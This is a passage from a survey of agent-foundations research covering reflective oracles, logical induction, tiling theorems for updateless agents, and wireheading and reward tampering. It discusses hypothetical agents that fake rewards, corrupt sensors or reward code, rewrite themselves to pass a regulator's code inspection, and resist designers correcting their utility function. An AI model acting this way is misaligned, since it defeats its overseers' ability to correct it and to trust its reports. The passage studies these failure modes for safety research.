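In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players. They supply one for repeated games whose rules the players know, and explain why earlier impossibility theorems do not apply. The best known of these theorems assumes that every randomising strategy in the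 class has a deterministic counterpart, and that the randomising strategy always makes the counterpart's move with at least some fixed probability. Some strategies that consult the oracle have no such counterpart.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. The assumption is more natural when an agent models only itself, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both its own behaviour and its environment.

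### Agents that predict their own actions

Ordinary AIXI plans every future move and assumes it will carry out the plan. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead learns to predict its own later actions, much as it learns to predict its environment. It then picks the action that looks best if it goes on behaving as predicted. Catt and colleagues' argument assumed that Self-AIXI was among the policies the agent considered, but they gave no class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct one. They do not show that the agent's behaviour then becomes optimal, because the argument for that needs a further condition that nobody has established for any class.

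*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to environments with many agents. Each agent has hypotheses about whole "universes", which include both the agent and its environment. The agent's own actions are therefore evidence about everything else, including what similar agents will do.

Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against another program and is 90% sure that they will both make the same choice. It expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 from defecting, so it cooperates. The agent is following evidential decision theory, under which it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action. Under causal decision theory, which Fallenstein and colleagues used for their agents, an agent considers only what its action causes. It would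 defect, because defecting yields 1 more whatever the other program does.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring short descriptions leads the agent to expect such similarities without being told about them. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the code needs to appear only once. They prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, approach a state in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, though those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Evidential reasoning also has a drawback that their twin example does not show. The agent at Troll Bridge stayed on the bank because it took its own crossing as evidence of faulty reasoning.

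### A market in sentences

Reflective oracles let an agent belong to its own class of hypotheses, but no real machine has such an oracle. Logical induction instead starts with a program that has limited time and is uncertain about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that revises its probabilities for logical sentences every day while a slow process lists more and more theorems.

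"Logical Induction" (2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% is a price of 70 cents. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is any strategy whose daily orders a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market at its prices.

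For example, suppose the market charges 5 cents a share for "the nth digit of π is a 7", for every n. A trader that buys one share for each of 1,000 digits pays $50. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, it collects about $100, and after a million digits it is about $50,000 ahead. A logical inductor must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated those digits.

To avoid paradox, the market also requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys a share at one price and sells it at a higher one must do neither at some price in between. A reader commenting on *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) outlines how the algorithm uses this rule. It combines the traders into a single "trading firm" and looks for prices at which the firm would not trade. Because the firm's orders also change continuously, a fixed-point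 theorem guarantees that such prices exist. No trader can exploit the market if the firm cannot.

A logical inductor is an ordinary program, so its sentences can describe its own prices. It has to do more computation than any of the traders it defends against, just as AIXI is more powerful than its hypotheses, but it can still have accurate beliefs about itself. It can also learn to trust PA. On day n, it assigns a probability to the statement that PA has no contradiction with a proof shorter than f(n), and this probability approaches 1 as n increases, however fast the computable function f grows. Its probability for the unrestricted statement that PA is consistent does not approach 1.

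### Trust in later prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about what an inductor believes about its own later beliefs. Suppose that on each day n the laboratory asks whether a new recipe is safe, and that the inductor will reconsider the recipe on day 2n. Today it thinks it is equally likely to assign safety a probability of 95% or 25% on that later day. Its probability today should already include any change it expects on average, so it should be close to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 60%.

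According to the self-trust theorem, if an inductor learned today that it would later be more than 90% confident that the recipe is safe, it would now be at least about 90% confident of that. This is a graded version of the soundness schema, "if my successor proves that this recipe is safe, then it is safe", which a parent that reasons in PA cannot assert.

The theorem allows a sensible exception because it uses a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one. Take the sentence "On day 2n, I will give this sentence a probability below 50%." If the inductor learned that its later probability would be 50% or more, it should conclude that the sentence is false rather than adopt that probability.

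The algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and cannot choose which questions to work on, so the laboratory could not direct it to concentrate on recipe 417. It also does not choose actions. Its self-trust applies to long series of questions. The errors shrink towards zero as n grows, but the theorem does not give their size for any particular recipe.

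### Tiling for logical inductors

Building an agent around an inductor extends the trust from beliefs to choices. Each turn the agent takes action 0 or action 1, whichever the inductor estimates has the higher expected utility. Utility depends on the whole endless sequence of actions. A restricted tiling result holds for this agent. Take any fixed list of actions, B, that a program can compute efficiently, and any fixed number of turns, such as ten. The agent eventually expects to do at least as well by making its own choices for those turns as by following B, with an error that shrinks towards zero.

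The proof goes forward one turn at a time. The agent prefers its own choice today to B's because it picks the action that looks best. It also expects its later self to prefer its own choice tomorrow, and by the self-trust theorems it can adopt that judgement now. The proof needs the strong assumption that the expected utility of "I take some action" is close to that of the particular action the agent goes on to take, even after several turns in which something else has chosen for it.

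Some environments violate the assumption, such as a game of Matching Pennies against a perfect predictor that always shows the opposite side. The agent always loses, so "I take some action" is worth 0. But looking back, the agent calculates that the side it didn't choose would have won each time, and comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each. It would then have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

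B cannot react to the environment or to the inductor's prices, so the result covers only rivals that the agent could simulate in full. But by the Vingean principle, the successors that matter are the ones it cannot simulate. The agent also gets no feedback on actions it does not take, which is a serious gap when the action is to rewrite its own code. If it forgets things over time, its later judgement may be worse than its present judgement in ways it can foresee.

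The number of turns also matters. An agent that was 99.9% sure of avoiding a lapse at each turn would be only about 37% sure of avoiding one for 1,000 turns. It might refuse to swim to a distant island because it did not trust itself to keep swimming, even though it was certain that anyone who kept swimming would arrive.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to avoid some of these obstacles by looking only one step ahead. Its agent outputs an action together with the program that will make the next choice. The post argues that an agent that maximises expected utility will always choose a successor that does the same, if the environment does not punish it merely for being that kind of agent and if it can compute what any rival program would do next. The agent can then copy a rival's best move instead of choosing the rival as its successor. For example, an agent rewarded for a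 dance it half remembers does not need to become a program that knows the steps if it can compute the next step.

The argument requires exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. It also fails if the agent sometimes explores at random, but without exploration the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes become unreliable. A commenter challenged another assumption, about trust in later beliefs. The author replied that the assumption was meant for questions the agent settles by the next turn, and later expressed less confidence in the general version.

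### A single irreversible rewrite

Reflective oracles exist, and agents that consult one play a Nash equilibrium from the first move. These results are exact, although a real program can only approach the oracle's answers. The results about learning hold in the limit. They include the Bayesian players' convergence to equilibrium, the success of Thompson sampling, and the accuracy, self-trust and tiling of logical inductors.

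A guarantee in the limit means that the error eventually stays within any given margin, but it does not bound how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give absurd prices for its first billion days and still satisfy all of their theorems. If an agent built on such an inductor has to decide on day 1,000 whether to replace its own code, the theorems do not rule out a disastrous choice.

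This matters less when an agent makes the same small decision every day, since later successes can make up for early mistakes. But if a rewrite cannot be undone, the agent decides only once and cannot correct a mistake later. The usual standard for learning agents compares an agent's prospects with the best that anyone could still achieve from the same situation. Even an agent that has ruined all its prospects meets this standard perfectly, because nothing better is possible any more.

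A bad rewrite can also stop the process that would have corrected the mistake. Traders correct a wrong price because they profit when the sentence is settled. After a rewrite, nobody observes how well the old code would have done, and the new code may not keep the market running. To rely on such an agent for a single rewrite, its designers would need a useful bound on the error of that one judgement on that day, and none of these theorems provides one.

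## Tiling theorems for expected-utility maximizers

Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs about itself are already good, instead of relying on guarantees in the limit. They ask whether an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change how it makes its later decisions. They follow up Armstrong's observation about probabilistic reasoning with tiling proofs, which they call mathematical sketches.

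Here, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two agents may be the same machine at different times, and a design tiles if its earlier self trusts its later self. Whether one agent trusts another depends on which modifications are available. For example, a manager may trust an employee when the only option is to dismiss her, but not when the manager can also correct one of her calculations.

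### Deciding as if before the coin toss

The agents in these theorems follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent uses its original prior to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Most agents instead update on what they observe and then choose the action that looks best.

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

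Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory therefore refuses to pay, and so gets nothing on tails. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays, so its design does not tile. A UDT agent already pays on heads and has nothing to gain from a rewrite.

An agent that updates in the ordinary way can also have a reason to pay the $10, though it may seem odd to pay for the sake of a tails result that did not happen. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, an agent that hears the request cannot tell whether the request is real or simulated. There is a 50% chance that the coin landed heads and the request is real, and a 50% chance that it landed tails and the request is part of the simulation. Paying costs $10 in the real case and earns $100 in the simulated one, so the agent's expected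 gain is again $45.

This argument works only if the simulated agent knows that it might be simulated and cares about the real agent's money. UDT needs neither condition, but it requires the agent's designers to supply a prior that the agent consults at every decision. An ordinary agent can decide using only its present beliefs.

### The red and green buttons

A policy specifies an action for every observation the agent might make. Write π* for the agent's own policy, u for utility and E for an average taken over the prior. UDT comes in two versions:

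- UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time. For an observation o, it picks the action a with the highest value of E(u | π*(o) = a), the utility it expects given that it responds to o with a.
- UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, chooses all its responses together. It picks the policy π with the highest value of E(u | π* = π).

Dai added the second version because an agent using the first can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button. It then loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is its second turn, and presses a button again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

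UDT 1.1 compares the possible policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 has to rely on what it believes it will do on the other turn. If it is 80% sure that it presses red there, whatever it does now, then the expected value of red is 0.8 × $5 = $4 and that of green is 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. With the same belief on the other turn, it presses red again and gets $5, and its belief turns out to be correct. It would press red at any confidence above two thirds. If the two turns looked identical to the agent, they would count as one observation with one response, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

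In a variant of this problem, the agent can also use its first turn to press green and alter its own circuits so that it presses green on the second turn too. This is worth $10, against $4 for pressing red, so the agent rewrites itself. UDT 1.0 therefore does not tile in every problem, and any tiling theorem about it has to exclude problems like this one.

### Theorems that assume most of the trust

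In the paper's model, a self-modification is an action that forces the agent to respond in a certain way to certain other observations. Each such action has a lookalike, which leaves the agent unmodified but which an observer couldn't distinguish from the real thing. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to. Any policy that includes self-modifications can be turned into an "effective policy" by replacing each one with its lookalike and writing the responses it would have forced directly into the policy. The effective policy behaves the same way from the outside but never modifies the agent.

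Policy Fairness is the assumption that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. An environment may fairly punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish any agent that left its own code alone.

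Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The two-line proof is that every self-modifying policy has an equally good effective policy, which UDT 1.1 could have chosen instead. The theorem is nearly trivial because UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so it never has to trust its later decisions when making earlier ones. No powerful agent could work this way in practice, and the Vingean principle is meant to rule out such designs.

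The corresponding theorem for UDT 1.0 also assumes Policy Coordination, which says that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's responses, considered on its own, also looks at least as good as the agent's own response. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself. By Policy Coordination, each response in the effective version therefore looks at least as good as the agent's own, and none of those responses is a self-modification. So UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The button example violates Policy Coordination because pressing green twice is worth more than pressing red twice, but a single press of green looks worse than a single press of red.

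Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying too. The agent trusts itself only because they assumed, without justification, that it believes its own decisions are good.

Both theorems also allow ties. Under Policy Fairness, the robot is indifferent between soldering and pretending to solder, so designers who wanted it to leave its circuits alone would have to add a tie-breaking rule.

### Trusting a choice that the agent has not worked out

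The paper's main theorem is also about UDT 1.0, but its proof has the agent reason about how it will decide. Suppose that on Monday the laboratory's agent can alter its circuits so that it will run recipe 417 if Tuesday's sensor reading is high. If it leaves its circuits alone, it will choose a recipe when it sees the reading. It knows the rule by which it will choose, but not which recipe the rule will select. The proof compares the alteration with the best thing the agent can do on Monday without modifying itself:

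1. Altering the circuits is worth exactly as much as pretending to, given that the agent would run recipe 417 on a high reading anyway. This assumption is Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That is worth no more than the best available pair, made up of a Monday action that modifies nothing and a recipe for a high reading.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best Monday action together with the statement "on a high reading, I run whichever recipe belongs to the best pair". The agent does not need to know which recipe that is. This assumption is Faith in Joint Argmax, where "argmax" means the option that gives the highest value.
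4. The recipe that belongs to the best pair is also the recipe that looks best on its own. This assumption is Action Coordination, and the buttons violate it.
5. The agent knows that it always runs the recipe that looks best on its own, so the statement in line 3 adds nothing to what it already believes. This assumption is Knowledge of Decision Procedure. What remains is the value of the best Monday action that modifies nothing.

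The alteration is therefore worth no more than leaving the circuits alone. A fifth assumption, Limited Self-Modification, allows each modification to change only one response. That response must belong to a different observation and must not itself be a modification.

Recipe 417 appears in the proof only as the choice that the alteration would force. The agent never predicts which recipe it will choose if it leaves its circuits alone, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. Line 3 lets the agent rely on the output of a calculation that it has not carried out, which is what the soundness schema was meant to let the laboratory parent do. The parent could not prove the schema, and Demski and colleagues assume line 3 without proving it.

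### How accurately the agent must value its own choice

Faith in Joint Argmax is a demanding assumption. An agent might easily know that its later self will pick the best option, but the assumption also requires it to value that unknown choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

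A small amount of self-doubt is enough to break the assumption. Suppose recipe 417 is the best response to a high reading and is worth 80. The agent has not finished the calculation that would confirm this, and it thinks there is a 25% chance that its later self will choose a recipe worth 60. It therefore values its later self's choice at 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75. Forcing itself to run recipe 417 looks like a gain of 5, so the agent chooses to modify itself.

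The theorem still holds if the agent overvalues its later choice, because line 3 only requires that the agent not undervalue it. An agent that valued the choice at 95 would leave its circuits alone, just as an accurate agent would. An overconfident agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions for not wanting to rewrite itself, but justified self-trust also requires accuracy.

The proof also puts one expected value inside another, so the agent's probabilities have to refer to themselves. Probabilistic reflection would allow this without contradiction, but no program can compute such probabilities. Reflective oracles would let the agent look up the result of its later calculation. Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of his research plans, that the agent could then foresee its own actions, which would avoid rather than solve the problem of trusting a choice it cannot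 predict.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed note, tries to weaken the assumption. It starts from the fact that the proof uses line 3 only once. So if the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look at most ε better than leaving the circuits alone. In the example with recipe 417, ε is 5.

The note also claims that this error shrinks to zero on average in an agent that learns from repeated decisions. One version of the argument assumes that the agent's response in one situation carries no information about its response in another. In another version, the agent tries every combination of responses infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent could learn what an alteration to its circuits was worth without making it, by pretending to make it and later choosing the response that the alteration would have forced. Even if the proofs are correct, this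 guarantee, too, holds only in the limit, and an agent cannot try every combination if some of them are disastrous.

### Rewrites outside the model

The main theorem covers only modifications that change one of an agent's responses, but a new version of the agent's software would probably change thousands at once. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this restriction considerably, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

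The model also ignores how long computation takes. An agent that reaches the same decisions twice as fast has the same policy, so the extra speed has no value in the model. But speed was the main reason to build the laboratory's successor. The theorems show that an agent does not want to interfere with its later self, whereas the Löbian obstacle concerned whether a parent could approve a successor better than itself. A paralyzed agent, which rejected every rewrite however good, would satisfy the conclusion of all three theorems.

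Fairness may fail in practice too. The theorems do not apply to Troll Bridge because the troll punishes the agent for its reasons for crossing, not for the crossing itself. A more ordinary case is a regulator that inspects an AI system's code and approves only certain designs. Even a system that behaved well might then have a good reason to rewrite itself.

### When the prior is poor

UDT has a further difficulty if the agent has limited time to think. Such an agent starts with poor beliefs, like the early prices of a logical inductor, and UDT would keep relying on them because it evaluates decisions from the prior.

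Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to explain what they would like to happen instead. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose all ten come up heads. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 11/12. If the coin lands tails, Omega has to consider what the agent would have done on heads, and it could do this in two ways:

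- Omega considers only what the agent would have done after these same ten heads. Paying is then worth 1/12 × 100 − 11/12 × 10, a loss of about 83 cents, so the UDT agent refuses.
- Omega considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and hands over the $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would have paid. Being willing to pay after ten heads now helps the agent in cases where the practice tosses came out differently, so it pays.

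The UDT agent takes the practice tosses into account exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues would like it to treat the results of its own thinking similarly, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to. They have not found a way to make this precise, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that would supply a suitable notion of observation, but several other problems remain. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier built a version of UDT based on logical induction, which the paper itself describes as not very good, and that work did not produce a tiling theorem.

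### Demski's later work

A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, followed in 2025. Demski calls it an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026). The first paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that have known effects and never fail. The second treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is more realistic. For example, a robot moving a heavy crate may crush its own power cable without having considered a self-modification.

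In his notes on writing the paper, Demski (abramdemski 2025) recalls that the idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who heard him give a talk and suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he started over several times. Communication is relevant to the button problem, where the agent does badly because on each of its two turns it has no information about the other.

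This work has largely stopped using Löb's theorem. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, one contributor says they have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results seem strong enough and rely on less suspicious-looking solutions. They would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have it prove each of its actions safe. But they still expect Löb-like reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents.

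Demski ultimately wants to find out when people can justifiably trust an AI system. The definition of trust already covers that case and the reverse, in which an AI system that trusted people would not want to interfere when they tried to correct it or shut it down. But in the theorems the earlier and later agents share a prior and a utility function, and a person and an AI system may share neither. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page on the research he supervises at a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case, though already difficult. According to MATS, a planned project would use a logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, then investigate when one inductor should trust the other.

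## Which agents wirehead: the theory from 2011 to 2022

The tiling theorems take an agent's utility function as given and address whether the agent would change how it pursues that utility. An agent that can rewrite itself might also wirehead. The name comes from experiments on rats by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) recounts that the rats neglected to eat so that they could keep stimulating themselves. Whether an artificial agent would do something similar depends on what it maximises and how it evaluates changes to itself.

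### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device for changing what they observe. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the result. The program initially passes everything through unchanged, but a cleaning robot, for example, could program the box to show a clean floor whatever its camera records.

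Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent:

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations.
- A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once only, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. The value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
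- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose honest work earns the agent an average of 0.6 per step, and it assigns probability p to the box existing. Trying to use the box is worth at least p per step. Ignoring it is worth at most 0.6p + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box if p exceeds 1/1.4, or about 71%, and may do so at lower values. If honest work earns r on average, the threshold is 1/(2 − r).

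The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower value of p. If it takes ten steps to reach the goal without the box but only three to use the box to display a sequence of observations that satisfies the utility function, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to replace a complicated world with a sequence that it can predict perfectly. But the knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

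Ring and Orseau describe these results as statements supported by arguments, not as theorems. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued before their paper that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not avoid the problem. If the machine's utility is the sum of the rewards it receives, it can soundly prove that using the box will increase its utility. Using the box also doesn't require the machine to trust a successor's reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle need not stop it. Requiring proof protects an agent from changes that lower its utility, but doesn't help if the utility function rewards the wrong thing.

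In a second model, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code, so the reinforcement-learning agent might be replaced by one that stops its perfect rewards. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the only possible replacement always sets the box to output 0, and where the agent can fake its reward while still seeing the rest of the world. The best behaviour for this agent is then the same as for a "survival agent", whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because they have to replace their observations to achieve their aims, and this blinds them to threats.

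Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to be a general artificial intelligence. But such an agent is of limited use to someone who wants a practical task done, such as cleaning the floor. Hibbard similarly objects that these agents have very specialised utility functions, and that designers need a remedy for wireheading in agents with other purposes.

### Utility over a model of the world

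Hibbard's remedy is to make utility depend on the agent's model of the world instead of directly on its observations. He illustrates this with his dogs, whose happiness matters to him. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief. A film about happy dogs would not change his judgement, because he knows films are make-believe.

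Hibbard's agent first infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. The model has internal states z, some of which the agent never observes directly. The utility of the history is then:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The agent averages the utilities of all possible states of the world, weighting each utility by how likely that state is. A cleaning robot of this kind would know that the box shows a clean floor whether or not the floor is clean. Seeing the picture would not make it more confident that the floor was clean, so the picture would not increase its utility.

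The agent also has an incentive to keep its observations accurate. In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent gets 1 whenever the action it chose on the previous step matches the variable. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the delusion box on all the time, it can only guess, so it averages 0.5. This incentive disappears if the environment is deterministic and the agent already has an accurate model, because it needs no further observations.

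Hibbard shows through two examples that his agents avoid the box, but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. His approach also requires designers to describe what they want before the agent has learned its model. For example, they might specify that John Smith should be healthy, and the agent would have to find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model. If it found no match, or the wrong one, the utility function would fail.

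On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard points out that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This fairly answers the objection that his method needs an accurate model, but a model can predict the world well and still be hard for designers to interpret.

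### Three ways to value a rewrite

An agent that cares about the real floor might still replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proved that his agent would not do so if it changed itself only for a strict improvement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed that whether an agent makes this replacement depends on how it calculates the value of a change.

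In their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and can also choose its next utility function or policy. They compare three ways of adding up future utility:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that it will keep following its present policy, whatever it does to itself.
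- A realistic agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy that the change would give it.

Suppose that an agent has ten steps left and can earn a utility of 0.6 per step through honest work. It could instead rewrite its utility function so that it always returns 1. Every action would then seem equally good to its later self, so suppose that it would do nothing, which the present utility function values at 0. Ignoring discounting, the three agents make these comparisons:

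| Agent | Value of honest work | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0 = 0 | Honest work |

The ignorant agent values the rewrite at 6 because it wrongly expects to keep working afterwards. The realistic agent knows that the new utility function would give it a score of 10, but its current utility function gives that score no value.

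Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, it is optimal to always choose the constant utility function. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1, this policy has a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how changing its utility function will affect its later behaviour, because the constant function assigns maximum utility to any behaviour.

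The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It may therefore rewrite itself or damage its own circuits by accident, with arbitrarily bad results according to its original utility function. Designers can build such an agent if they assume that its actions affect only the outside world.

According to the theorem about the realistic agent, if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations without affecting its actions. It may also adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it will never reach. Hibbard's result required the agent to leave itself unchanged in a tie, a rule that would make even an ignorant agent safe. The new theorem allows the agent to break ties in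 any way.

The theorem assumes that neither the environment nor the utility function responds to the self-modification itself. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and can calculate the expected utility of every resulting policy. The realistic agent therefore does not face a problem of self-trust. By contrast, the parent in the Löbian obstacle may have the right attitude to its utility function and still be unable to establish that its successor will act well.

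Preserving the utility function is desirable only if it was right in the first place. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers intend the function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent may remove its own ability to learn. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

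The theorem also does not rule out tampering with observations. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility function to 1. A realistic agent would not use the command. But if its utility function reads the reward reported by the chess program, the agent could alter that program to report a win. They use the word "wireheading" only for this second kind of interference, whereas the broader definition used here covers both.

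### Reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter addressed interference with observations. They wanted to keep the main convenience of reinforcement learning, which is that people can reward good results without writing down a complete utility function. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function.

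This is not enough by itself, because the agent can tamper with the evidence. Suppose the chess agent considers two utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under the first, which has a probability of 2/3, and +1 under the second, which has a probability of 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and alter its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function gives a lost position a value of 1, so the agent would then be certain that losing was good. It expects a utility of 1 from this plan and 0 from the neutral position, so it prefers to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, their agent makes the same choices as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

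The restriction compares two of the agent's beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r. The agent may take an action only if these agree for every reward and for every state that might result:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

If the agent lost without altering its sensor, it would expect a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, which is also the probability that losing is worth 1. After altering the sensor, it would expect a reward of 1 with certainty, so the rule forbids the alteration. The agent now values losing at (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3 and chooses the neutral position.

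This rule forbids actions that would shift the agent's beliefs about the true utility function in a direction it can predict. The agent can still learn from the rewards it sees. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make you more confident that there is milk, but seeing it should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would break the rule.

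They prove that the value of any permitted action is its expected utility under the agent's current beliefs about the true utility function. The observed reward does not appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state where its sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule allowed the new agent to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

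The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one action satisfies the rule, and that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In the simulation, Everitt and Hutter made them agree by deriving the prior from two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. They also assume that sensors are not corrupted unless the agent has a reason to corrupt them.

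Hibbard's proposal also faces a further difficulty. The agent's sensor is part of the world, so "my sensor reports a reward of 1" describes a state of the world, just as "the floor is clean" does. An agent whose utility function values the first state will favor wireheading, even though the function depends only on the agent's model. Designers would have to exclude such functions or give them very low probabilities.

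### Reward function, feedback and observations

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a revised version of a 2019 paper, brought these remedies into one framework. An agent can tamper with three parts of the process that produces its reward:

- The reward function is the program that calculates the reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might use the bug to set its own score.
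- Feedback trains or updates the reward function. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write an update of its own that gives it the maximum reward.
- Observations tell the reward function what has happened. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

The rats' electrode is a real example of the first kind, because it produced the reward directly. Virtual reality is a mild example of tampering with observations.

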